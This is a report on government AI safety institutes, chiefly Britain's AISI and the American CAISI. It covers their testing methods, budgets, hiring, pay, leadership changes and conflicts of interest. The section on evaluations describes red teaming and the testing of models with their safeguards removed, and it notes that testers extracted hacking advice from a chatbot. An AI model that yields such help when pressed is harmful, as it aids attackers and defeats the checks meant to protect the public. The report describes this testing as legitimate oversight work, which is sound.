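# Government AI safety institutes: budgets, hiring, leadership, and whether countries can rely on each other's model tests

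## What AI safety institutes do and what testing a model requires

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The first dates from November 2023. The best funded is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, and several other countries also have institutes. They mainly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Most have no power to block a model's release.

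According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), companies based in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models. People use those models nearly everywhere. A government elsewhere can hire its own testers or practise reliance, which means basing its decisions on tests by another country's institute. At the end of November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. How much AISI can help them depends first on what testing a model requires.

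### Origins and names

The British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In November, when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results. It adds that some questions, especially about national security, require secret knowledge that only governments hold. The countries at the summit agreed that results should be shared with other countries where the models would be deployed, if that could be done safely, so the idea that one country's tests might serve others dates from the institutes' founding.

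The Biden administration created an American AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in 10 other countries, including France and Japan, and credit British assistance for many of them. An international network has linked the institutes since November 2024.

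On February 14, 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It adds that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that the work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both were mostly right. The institute kept its plans to test for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and loss of human control, but its 2023 evaluation priorities had also included biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy, and at least some of these were dropped.

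The American institute took the name CAISI in June 2025. It says it works on "demonstrable risks", according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By October the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. It did most of its work under the name CAISI.

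### One evaluation from start to finish

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) gives a detailed public account of the testing process. It is old for this field, and some of what it describes was still being piloted, but the steps are clear.

Testing depends on pre-deployment access, a developer's permission to test a model before its public release. AISI wants the public version of the model and also a "helpful only" version, which follows instructions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It wants to switch the remaining safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen tasks). It also asks for technical discussions with the people who know the model best, and for guarantees that the developer will not log the test questions. American practice looks similar. In *CAISI Signs Agreements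 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), NIST reported that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

The institute usually chooses which risks to test for long before it receives a particular model. In 2024 AISI examined help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber offence, effects on individuals and society, a model's ability to act on its own, and safeguards. It chose these areas for the size of the possible harm and for what a government could add. For each risk, the testers try to write down a path from capability to harm, such as from skill at certain kinds of coding to an attack on critical infrastructure, and this path determines the test. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read as if an inexperienced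 person wrote them, and the testers may copy them from recorded conversations.

The testers then need tasks. The least laborious are sets of questions, for which subject experts write marking schemes. Another AI model applies these schemes after the testers have checked its marks against those of human experts. For cyber skills, AISI relies heavily on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model uses software tools to try to find a hidden item in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model. The most laborious method is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. Because it would be unsafe to ask people to do the harmful task itself, the testers use harmless substitutes and then have to show that success on a substitute indicates ability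 to do the harmful task.

AISI prepares all this in advance, including a draft of the report, because it has little time with the model. Once access begins, the researchers spend much of their effort on elicitation, the search for prompts, settings and tools that bring out the most the model can do. They run the model without safeguards to estimate its dangerous capabilities, and with safeguards to see how much work an attacker would need to reach them. The capability estimate can easily be too low, since testers may not find the approach that lets the model complete a task. In 2024 AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the limit of a model's abilities. The estimate can also be too high if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later score, so AISI uses separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

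A raw score means little by itself, so testers compare it with the scores of earlier models and of people, either experts or novices depending on the risk. Comparing models with people takes some care because people's scores depend on how much time they get, whether they can use the internet and whether anyone pays them to try hard.

The report goes to the developer, ideally in time to repair a safeguard before release. Institutes do not always publish their results. AISI published results for four language models in its first year. But at Munich in 2025, Kyle said that he had told AISI to test models from any country, and that Britain would share those results with allies and could not discuss them publicly. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The same article notes that the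 documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models list vulnerabilities AISI found. A government that does not receive an institute's results may therefore see only the developer's summary of the test.

### What a test uses up

The AI Security Institute reports how long its tests take but not what they cost, so the split below between lasting and repeated costs is an inference from the testing steps.

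| Work | What it needs | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping paths to harm | Biologists, security specialists, classified knowledge | Once for each risk, then revisions |
| Writing tasks and marking schemes; measuring human baselines | Subject experts, researchers, test subjects | Once for each set of tasks, until models outgrow it |
| Testing software and secure systems | Engineers, security staff, secure premises | Once, plus upkeep |
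| Setting up the model and eliciting its capabilities | Researchers, the developer's engineers | Every model |
| Automated tests | Computing power | Every model |
| Red teaming and uplift studies | Specialists, test subjects, weeks of time | Every model that gives cause for concern |
| Checking and reporting results | Senior researchers, outside advisers | Every model |

Every row includes salaries, which an institute pays whether or not a new model has arrived that month. Security is a larger expense than it may seem, because testers hold a company's unreleased product and notes on how to get dangerous help from it. AISI limits access to named groups and assigns a code name to each main company and each pre-deployment exercise. CAISI's agreements also support testing in classified environments, with evaluators from elsewhere in the US government.

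Items that last from one test to the next are the easiest to share. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, including the American one. A second institute that tests the same model still has to pay the costs that recur with each test, and it takes up more of the developer's engineers' time.

Testing a model before release takes time, which an institute cannot buy. AISI's 2024 scheme has three levels. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, more manual work takes another one to two weeks, and a full investigation with expert red teaming takes several weeks more. If "several" means at least three, a model that triggers all three levels in sequence needs five weeks or longer. The American scheme, set out in Executive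 Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), provides for up to 30 days of government access before a developer passes a model to other trusted partners. AISI's full sequence would not fit in that period unless the levels overlapped or testing continued after the handover. AISI has considered doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" version of the model, but in 2024 it was still an open question how similar the proxy must be.

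### Advisers, regulators and access

AISI and CAISI are advisers. They report what they find but cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release, as a regulator can. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that the British institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. The reasons for this modesty were scientific as well as political. In 2024 AISI considered the science too young for its tests to serve as certificates, and a legal veto would not have changed that.

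Advisory institutes mostly get access to models through voluntary agreements, since developers have no legal duty to let them test. By May 2026 CAISI had such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Signing gives developers independent support for their safety claims and access to government testers, who know things about weapons and attackers that a company doesn't. Pressure may also play a part. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* questions how voluntary the American scheme is, given the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic. On paper it is entirely voluntary, since the order rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence or preclearance. The detailed framework was complete in August 2026 but still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models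 remains hidden*. OpenAI has asked for mandatory testing by CAISI. The Decoder attributes this partly to business interest, because large companies could bear the burden more easily than small ones.

A voluntary agreement can lapse with no remedy. In the autumn of 2026, AISI's early access to new models was interrupted for 17 days after the White House asked American developers to withhold them. By October 12, AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to a speech by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the public testers disagree about a risk. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety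 and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants a separate regulator with powers to pause training and prohibit deployment. AISI would remain an adviser, supplying the technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks are acceptable.

Nothing of the kind was in force by the end of November 2026, when Burnham was still asking companies to cooperate. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, says the measures Narayan announced in October contain "no obligation on AI developers". Among the larger testing bodies, only the EU AI Office has legal powers over developers. It is the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Testers with legal access would probably still need companies' goodwill, because a law can more easily make a company hand over a model than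 make it have the frank technical conversations that AISI considers important to a good test.

### How to read the budget figures

Published budgets for these institutes mix different kinds of funding. The £100 million of 2023 was initial funding for the Taskforce, not tied to a single year. The government then promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year. The difference between £100 million and £66 million therefore does not establish that funding was cut.

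In the United States, Congress may authorise a sum, which only permits later funding, and must then appropriate it, which grants the money for a given year. Transformer reports that a draft bill would authorise $100 million for CAISI, while its actual funding for 2026 was about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. On that basis, the article puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Without the loan, the ratio is nearly nine. Actual spending can be lower than funding when an institute cannot fill its posts, because it does not pay those salaries.

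AISI is distributing more than £15 million in grants, which pay for research by outside teams and do not add testers to its own staff. It lists the grants separately from the £66 million without stating whether one includes the other. It also cites priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. These are shared national machines, and AISI cannot spend their value on anything else. The £66 million also funds AISI's own research on making models safer, so not all of it goes to testing.

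## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute: the largest budget and how it hires

### Which years each sum covers

AISI's funding is easier to follow from 2025 on, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes it by financial year (April to March). DSIT allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26. The Treasury promised it another £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the £240 million as part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. DSIT's spending plans divide it into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30.

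Under these plans, AISI's budget fell by £6 million, about 9%, in April 2026 and would then stay flat until 2030 while prices rose. The £66 million that the institute still reported in mid-2026 was therefore probably the previous year's figure. A Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint ran in September 2026 cites both the £240 million and an annual budget of about £66 million. Together, those figures imply that the money will last about three and a half years, but DSIT planned to spend it over four years, at £60 million a year.

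*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from May, reports a total of £360 million but doesn't say which years it covers. The published sums don't produce this total. The £66 million and the £240 million add up to £306 million, and including the initial £100 million from 2023 brings them to £406 million. The £54 million gap between £306 million and £360 million could be what the Taskforce and the institute actually spent before April 2025, but that is a guess.

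In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, then included the sum in his Budget. Neither account says which years the money covers. It would raise AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year if spread over the three financial years from April 2027, or to £90 million if spread over four years that include 2026/27. The £240 million and the £120 million also add up to £360 million, but the New York Times printed its £360 million total five months before Healey announced the new money.

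| Sum | Years it covers | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | From 2023, no single year | Initial funding for the Taskforce |
| £66 million | 2025/26 | One year's allocation |
| £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year |
| £360 million | Not stated | Press total of May 2026, not reconciled |
| £120 million | Not stated | Addition of October 2026 |

Comparisons with the United States depend on which of these figures is used. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report from the end of November, puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. That implies an AISI budget of about $80 million, or £60 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times article. The Associated Press therefore seems to have left out the October money, and the gap between the two budgets may soon widen.

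AISI's budget is still small by the standards of British research spending. Its £240 million is about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion of public research and development that DSIT is responsible for over the four years to 2030.

### What the money pays for

DSIT's allocation tables give AISI one figure a year, with no split between staff, computing and grants. Pay is probably the largest part, and it can be estimated. *Director AISI*, a June 2026 job advert from the institute, gives a total of about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. If 100 technical employees all earned £145,000, the most that anyone below the senior leaders can get, and the other 100 earned £54,415, the salary advertised for a strategy post at AISI, salaries would total about £20 million a year. Adding the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% brings this to about £26 million, or 43% of a £60 million budget.

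This rough estimate overstates the pay of technical staff, since they can't all be at the ceiling, but it omits payroll taxes and the higher pay of senior leaders. About £34 million would remain for computing, grants, premises and everything else, so the error would have to be very large for salaries to use up the budget.

It is hard to tell how much of that remainder goes to outside grants. According to the director's advert, AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams, or about £450,000 a team. The institute's website gives a lower figure, more than £15 million, which may count something different. Neither source shows how much came from AISI's own budget or in which year. AISI also has priority access to national computers, so part of the computing it uses may never appear in its accounts.

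### How the institute grew

Ian Hogarth writes in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the department employed one AI researcher when he arrived as chair in June 2023. By the time the report was published in May 2024, the technical team had grown to more than 30, and the institute was about to open an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) reports over 100 technical staff and more than 30 advanced models tested since the institute began. The New York Times gives a total of "roughly 100 employees", which appears to count only technical staff.

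About half the institute's staff therefore work on policy, operations, delivery and national security rather than research and engineering. Some of this work is needed because the institute is part of a government, and some of it provides things a company or charity can't, such as contact with the intelligence agencies.

### Hiring without open competition

British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition, which takes time. Applicants for the two senior posts that AISI advertised in June 2026 had to send a CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Shortlisted candidates then faced an informal "fireside chat", a take-home task, an exercise with staff and a panel interview, and needed security vetting before they could start. AI companies normally take one week from application to first day, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist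 recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of civil service hiring. The Commission also says in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* that the service "simply struggles to recruit" in fields such as AI.

The law allows exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. Departments can generally make such appointments themselves for up to two years in grades below senior Pay Band 2, but they need the Civil Service Commission's approval for more senior posts. The Civil Service Commission (2024) restated this rule in a letter to heads of department.

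In 2024 AISI asked the Commission for a faster way to hire, arguing that it had to set up a team urgently and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The two bodies piloted "Class Approvals", under which the Commission approves a type of post and a way of filling it instead of judging each appointment separately. AISI could then hire a small number of people on those terms, which included technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported back regularly, and the Commission extended the pilot, raised the number of exceptions the department was allowed and later offered the method to other organisations.

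The Commission's list of *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) includes two senior AISI appointments from April 2025. AISI filled the post of head of testing with a 24-month temporary appointment and used an exception for its head of alignment.

Skipping open competition lets managers hire people they already know. AI safety is a small field, so this is a risk even if everyone acts in good faith. In its 2024 letter, the Commission mentioned public interest in recent appointments by exception and the importance of trust in them. Its safeguards are interviews, monitoring and publication, but it publishes names only for exceptions at Pay Band 2 and above. Outsiders can't tell from the list how many of the 100 or so technical staff were hired without open competition.

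Independent judgements of how well the arrangement has worked are also hard to find. The Commission calls the pilot successful, and Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, said it had let the institute "compete successfully" for sought-after people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri agree that AISI has brought top technical talent into government, but the evidence they link to is the Commission's own article. The growth from 30 to over 100 technical staff in about two years is better evidence that the method works, at least for recruiting.

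Nationality rules and vetting still slow hiring. The director's post was open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and to some others with settled rights in Britain. For the post of chief research officer, the government was willing to look for another way to hire candidates from a wide range of countries, but warned that this could delay their start. AISI does hire foreigners. The head of its red team, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who joined after Harvard instead of taking a job in San Francisco.

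### Pay inside and outside

AISI has difficulty hiring candidates who get through its process because its pay, though high for the civil service, is low for the AI industry.

| Post | Annual pay | Expected minimum stay |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy lead | £54,415 | Not stated |
| Staff below senior leaders | Up to £145,000 | Varies |
| Director | £100,000 to £162,500 | Three years |
| Director general, who supervises the director | Up to £174,000 | Not stated |
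| Chief research officer | £230,000 to £240,000 | One year |

The last row comes from the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, also a June 2026 advert, and the director general's pay comes from Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. Unusually for a government department, a researcher near the top of the researcher pay range can earn more than a director at the bottom of the director range, and the chief research officer would earn at least £56,000 more than the director general, who is in charge of the whole area. The government evidently decided that normal pay grades would not attract a leading scientist.

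Even so, AI companies pay far more. The New York Times article reports that many of AISI's staff gave up "multimillion-dollar" packages. AISI pays at most about $195,000, so if "multimillion" means at least $2 million, they earn less than a tenth of what they could have. The article describes only some recruits, and its description is no substitute for contracts or data on average industry pay. A junior engineer would probably give up much less.

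Much of the difference probably comes from shares. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 the New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion, about 225 times as much. No employee's stake grew by quite that much, because new share issues dilute early holdings. But a government has nothing similar to offer, and raising salaries would not close the gap.

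AISI could afford a smaller rise. An extra £100,000 for each of 100 technical staff would cost about £13 million a year with pension contributions, roughly a fifth of the £60 million budget and well within the range of the October money. But it would also pay some researchers more than the advertised pay for the chief research officer, and ministers would have to defend that to nurses and teachers. So AISI's pay is probably limited more by what the government is willing to pay its employees than by the institute's total budget.

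The additional £120 million can therefore pay for more people at current rates, more computing and more grants, but it won't do much to attract candidates weighing seven-figure offers. The same Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Both will need people with skills like those of AISI's cyber team. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them.

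AISI can attract recruits with the work itself. Its testers examine unreleased models from several competing companies, whereas a company employee mostly sees their own employer's. The results go to ministers and the security services. Some recruits describe the job as a "tour of duty", a temporary period of public service.

### How many people leave

AISI does not appear to have published its turnover rate, or how many people have left and where they went. Its technical staff has grown, so it has hired more of them than it has lost, but turnover could still be low or quite high.

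Because it appoints staff for two years, AISI may have to recruit continually. If all 100 technical staff left after 24 months, it would have to hire about 50 people a year to stay the same size. The real number must be lower because some people stay longer, but AISI still needs to be able to hire quickly after 2024. A wave of appointments in one year also tends to produce a wave of departures two years later. This turnover is a problem because AISI may get only a few weeks with a new model, and new staff will not know the tests or the company's engineers as well as the people they replaced.

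Fixed terms have advantages too, although a permanent staff would remember more. Someone who has just left a company knows how the latest models work, and this knowledge goes out of date fast, so regular turnover may keep the staff's knowledge current. Fixed terms may also make recruiting easier, because people may accept a large pay cut for two years that they would refuse for ten.

Leaders' departures are the best documented, and none of the three leaders below left for a job at an AI company. This is weak evidence about staff in general, since the companies are more likely to want researchers than leaders.

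### Three directors in three years

Oliver Ilott, a career official who had been deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister, was AISI's founding director. In August 2025 he became the department's interim director general for AI (official biography, DSIT, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*). He had left the institute but still oversaw it as part of his new role.

Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director in about September 2025. The news came out in October, when Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that he had joined the month before and that AISI had confirmed his role only after the publication asked. Transformer expected the choice to strengthen AISI's ties with the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints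 intelligence agency official as director*, saw the appointment as a step away from safety and towards security and defence. The institute's renaming in February 2025 fits that view, but its adverts of June 2026 still listed alignment and control, which aim to keep AI systems under human direction, among its research areas.

Beaumont led AISI on an interim basis for about 11 months. In August 2026 AISI named Henry de Zoete as director, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had long advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute. Before that he co-founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy deals. Nate Burnikell, a civil servant for the past decade, became chief strategy officer at the same time. De Zoete was still in post on November 30, 2026, when he and Burnikell wrote the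 *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as "AISI's Directors".

UKTN also reported that the government had scrapped DSIT. At the end of November, AISI's website still listed the institute as part of that department, so it is unclear which minister's budget the £60 million a year will come from.

### Why the scientists may matter more

The director does not run AISI's science, so having three directors in three years is less destabilising than it sounds. The June adverts describe the director and the chief research officer as equal co-leaders. The director handles policy, national security and operations. The chief research officer chooses what to study, answers for the quality of the results and deals directly with the companies' researchers. The chief research officer also has to attract other scientists, who often choose a job for the people they will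 work with. Companies give AISI access voluntarily, so it helps if their engineers respect the person asking for it.

Until recently the technical leaders also stayed longer. Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, joined in October 2023, was chief technology officer by May 2024, and served under all three directors. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at AI companies, was a research director by May 2024 and chief scientist in June 2026. Between them they worked at AISI for most of its existence, while it built the tests it now runs on each new model. Yarin Gal, a third research director in 2024, no longer appeared among the leaders on AISI's website in June 2026, though he may only have changed roles.

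This continuity is now weaker. From August 2025 Leung divided her time between AISI and Downing Street, where she was the prime minister's AI adviser (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She stays on as vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). AISI can still ask for her advice, but she no longer manages its technical work day to day.

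It is unclear whether anyone has taken the post of chief research officer. The government asks the director to stay for at least three years but the chief research officer for only one, though neither expectation is binding. The shorter term is odd if the aim is continuity. It may reflect how long a top researcher will realistically stay out of industry, but it means planning for frequent turnover in the job that is harder to fill.

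There is also a case for the director. Scientific reputation does not persuade a finance ministry, and it did not protect AISI in the autumn of 2026, when the White House interrupted its early access to American models and governments had to settle the matter. If AISI's main difficulties become diplomatic, a director who knows Downing Street well could help it more than another distinguished scientist would.

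### Testers who used to work for the companies

Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests. He sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. He told the New York Times that the decision was "expensive", and given the rise in Anthropic's value since 2023, he surely gave up a large gain.

The sale removed the most direct conflict, because Hogarth no longer gains if a test makes Anthropic look good. It also shows how much a strict rule can cost the people it covers. Researchers who leave a company with shares in it may face the same choice, and for some the shares will be worth more than a lifetime of civil service pay. It is less clear whether AISI requires all such recruits to sell, as its chair did.

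Staff may also have conflicts of interest that don't involve shares. AISI's technical staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and AISI tests all three companies' models. These staff may judge old colleagues kindly or share their assumptions about which risks matter. Those on two-year terms will soon need another job, and the companies they are testing are the obvious employers. Even an honest tester may hesitate to word a finding harshly, and that is enough to affect a report. The institute also needs the companies' goodwill for its next test, which gives it another reason to soften its findings.

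The main defence of hiring from AI companies is that few other people can do the work. People learn how to find out what a model can do largely by building and studying such models, and many of those with this skill work at the companies. An institute that refused to hire them would be more independent but would probably miss more of what models can do. AISI also recruits from universities, AI safety organisations and the intelligence agencies.

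The Bloomberg column in Mint goes further, arguing that AISI has no commercial conflicts of interest and that London gives it some distance from Silicon Valley's money and beliefs. The institute sells nothing, so it has no commercial conflicts of its own, but individual staff may still have them. The column also reports that many of the staff worry in private about new models and want more government intervention, which one would not expect of people who are lenient toward their former employers. It quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who thinks AISI "would be a good candidate" to evaluate companies' models. Suleyman runs a developer, Microsoft AI, so his approval is little evidence of whether AISI is strict.

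AISI's record suggests that its testers aren't trying to please the companies. According to the New York Times, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. But AISI keeps much of its research private, and strict non-disclosure agreements bind its staff. Companies wouldn't give AISI access without these agreements, which protect their secrets, but the agreements also prevent outsiders from checking whether AISI has ever softened a finding.

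The British government has its own ties to these companies. The October package that gave AISI £120 million included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from AISI, and the credits do not go to the testers. But the government employs the testers, and it now has a reason to stay on good terms with both companies. Rules about individuals' shares cannot address that.

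## The United States centre: a small budget and repeated changes of director

### Ten million dollars a year

Britain's AISI could afford to pay its researchers more, but ministers seem unwilling to. CAISI, its American counterpart, has too little money to raise salaries much even if the government wanted to. Congress gave it $10 million a year for fiscal 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that period, CAISI agreed to test models from more companies.

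This money is easily confused with the larger sums that NIST, CAISI's parent institute, spends on AI. According to the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, NIST received $1.85 billion in total, with instructions to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million on CAISI. Congress therefore set no minimum for CAISI. The quoted wording does not make clear whether the $10 million is part of the $55 million. Either way, the $10 million is about half a percent of NIST's budget.

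CAISI's $10 million loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to help civilian agencies modernise their technology. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that since May 2025 the fund has given priority to full repayment but still considers partial repayment for urgent projects. If CAISI has to repay the full amount, the loan will eventually cost it a year's appropriation. Because the fund is for technology projects, CAISI can probably use the loan more easily for computing and software than for salaries.

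The Trump administration has asked Congress to increase CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to budget slides from June (NIST, 2026). The starting figure may include $1 million that NIST adds from its own funds. The stated purpose is faster innovation and "global adoption of American AI", so testing might get only part of the increase. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

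In April, a House subcommittee proposed $1.3 billion for NIST, compared with the $854 million that Trump requested (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *House panel reins in Trump’s proposed cuts to science funding*). But $275 million of the subcommittee's figure is for projects that individual members of Congress chose, and according to NIST's slides, its laboratories would get $725.4 million, slightly less than under the administration's plan. Under either plan, expanding CAISI would probably mean taking money from other laboratory work.

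By the end of November, Congress had not settled the 2027 budget. It had passed none of the regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on October 1, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law funds the government until December 11, largely at 2026 levels, so CAISI has probably begun its fourth year at about $10 million. Neenan (2026), in *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*, considers another stopgap possible. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on November 12, and the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no sum for CAISI.

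### How much would be enough

H.R. 9363, a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte calls this amount "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he proposed $100 million a year when the House science committee considered the bill in June 2026, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI needs. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

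According to Transformer, a House rule was also an obstacle, because it stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, and the ceiling for CAISI was $20 million. The $20 million therefore reflects what the rules allowed, not an estimate of what testing costs. Obernolte offered no breakdown for his $100 million either.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo written when CAISI's budget was already $10 million, makes a more detailed proposal. It describes an enlarged centre with 80 to 150 technical staff, an annual budget of $67–155 million and a one-off setup cost of $155–275 million. If the lower budget is for the smaller staff and the higher budget for the larger, the centre would spend between about $840,000 and $1 million a year per technical employee, only a fraction of it on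 salaries.

Security accounts for much of the rest. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. The memo proposes a computing facility that has no connection to outside networks and can withstand attacks by foreign states. It could be fairly small, with 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Most of the setup money would therefore presumably go on protecting the chips rather than buying them. For less sensitive tests, the centre would borrow computing power from the Energy Department's laboratories.

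The enlarged centre would also do things that CAISI doesn't do now, such as warning the president directly about AI emergencies and funding research on keeping AI under control. A centre that only tested models could cost less, although testing may be getting more expensive. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books flights. Testers once only had to check whether the agent had booked the right flight, but they now have to look at every step it took, because a correct booking can hide a serious mistake.

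| Annual sum | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriated for each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| $5 million | Half of the two-year loan |
| $20 million | Authorisation in H.R. 9363, not yet law |
| $28 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate, in an amendment he withdrew |
| $67–155 million | Federation of American Scientists' proposal, plus setup costs |

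H.R. 9363 would give CAISI about a quarter of AISI's budget, and the administration's request would give it about a third. The memo allows at least 18 months for the new centre to reach full capacity, because secure buildings take a long time to plan and construct. If Congress paid for the whole plan in December 2026, the centre would be ready around the middle of 2028 at the earliest.

### What has happened in Congress since the summer

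The House science committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on June 25. It was one of 11 bills that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan had made from a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which would otherwise have needed to go through as many as eight committees. None of the science committee's bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). At that point, Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

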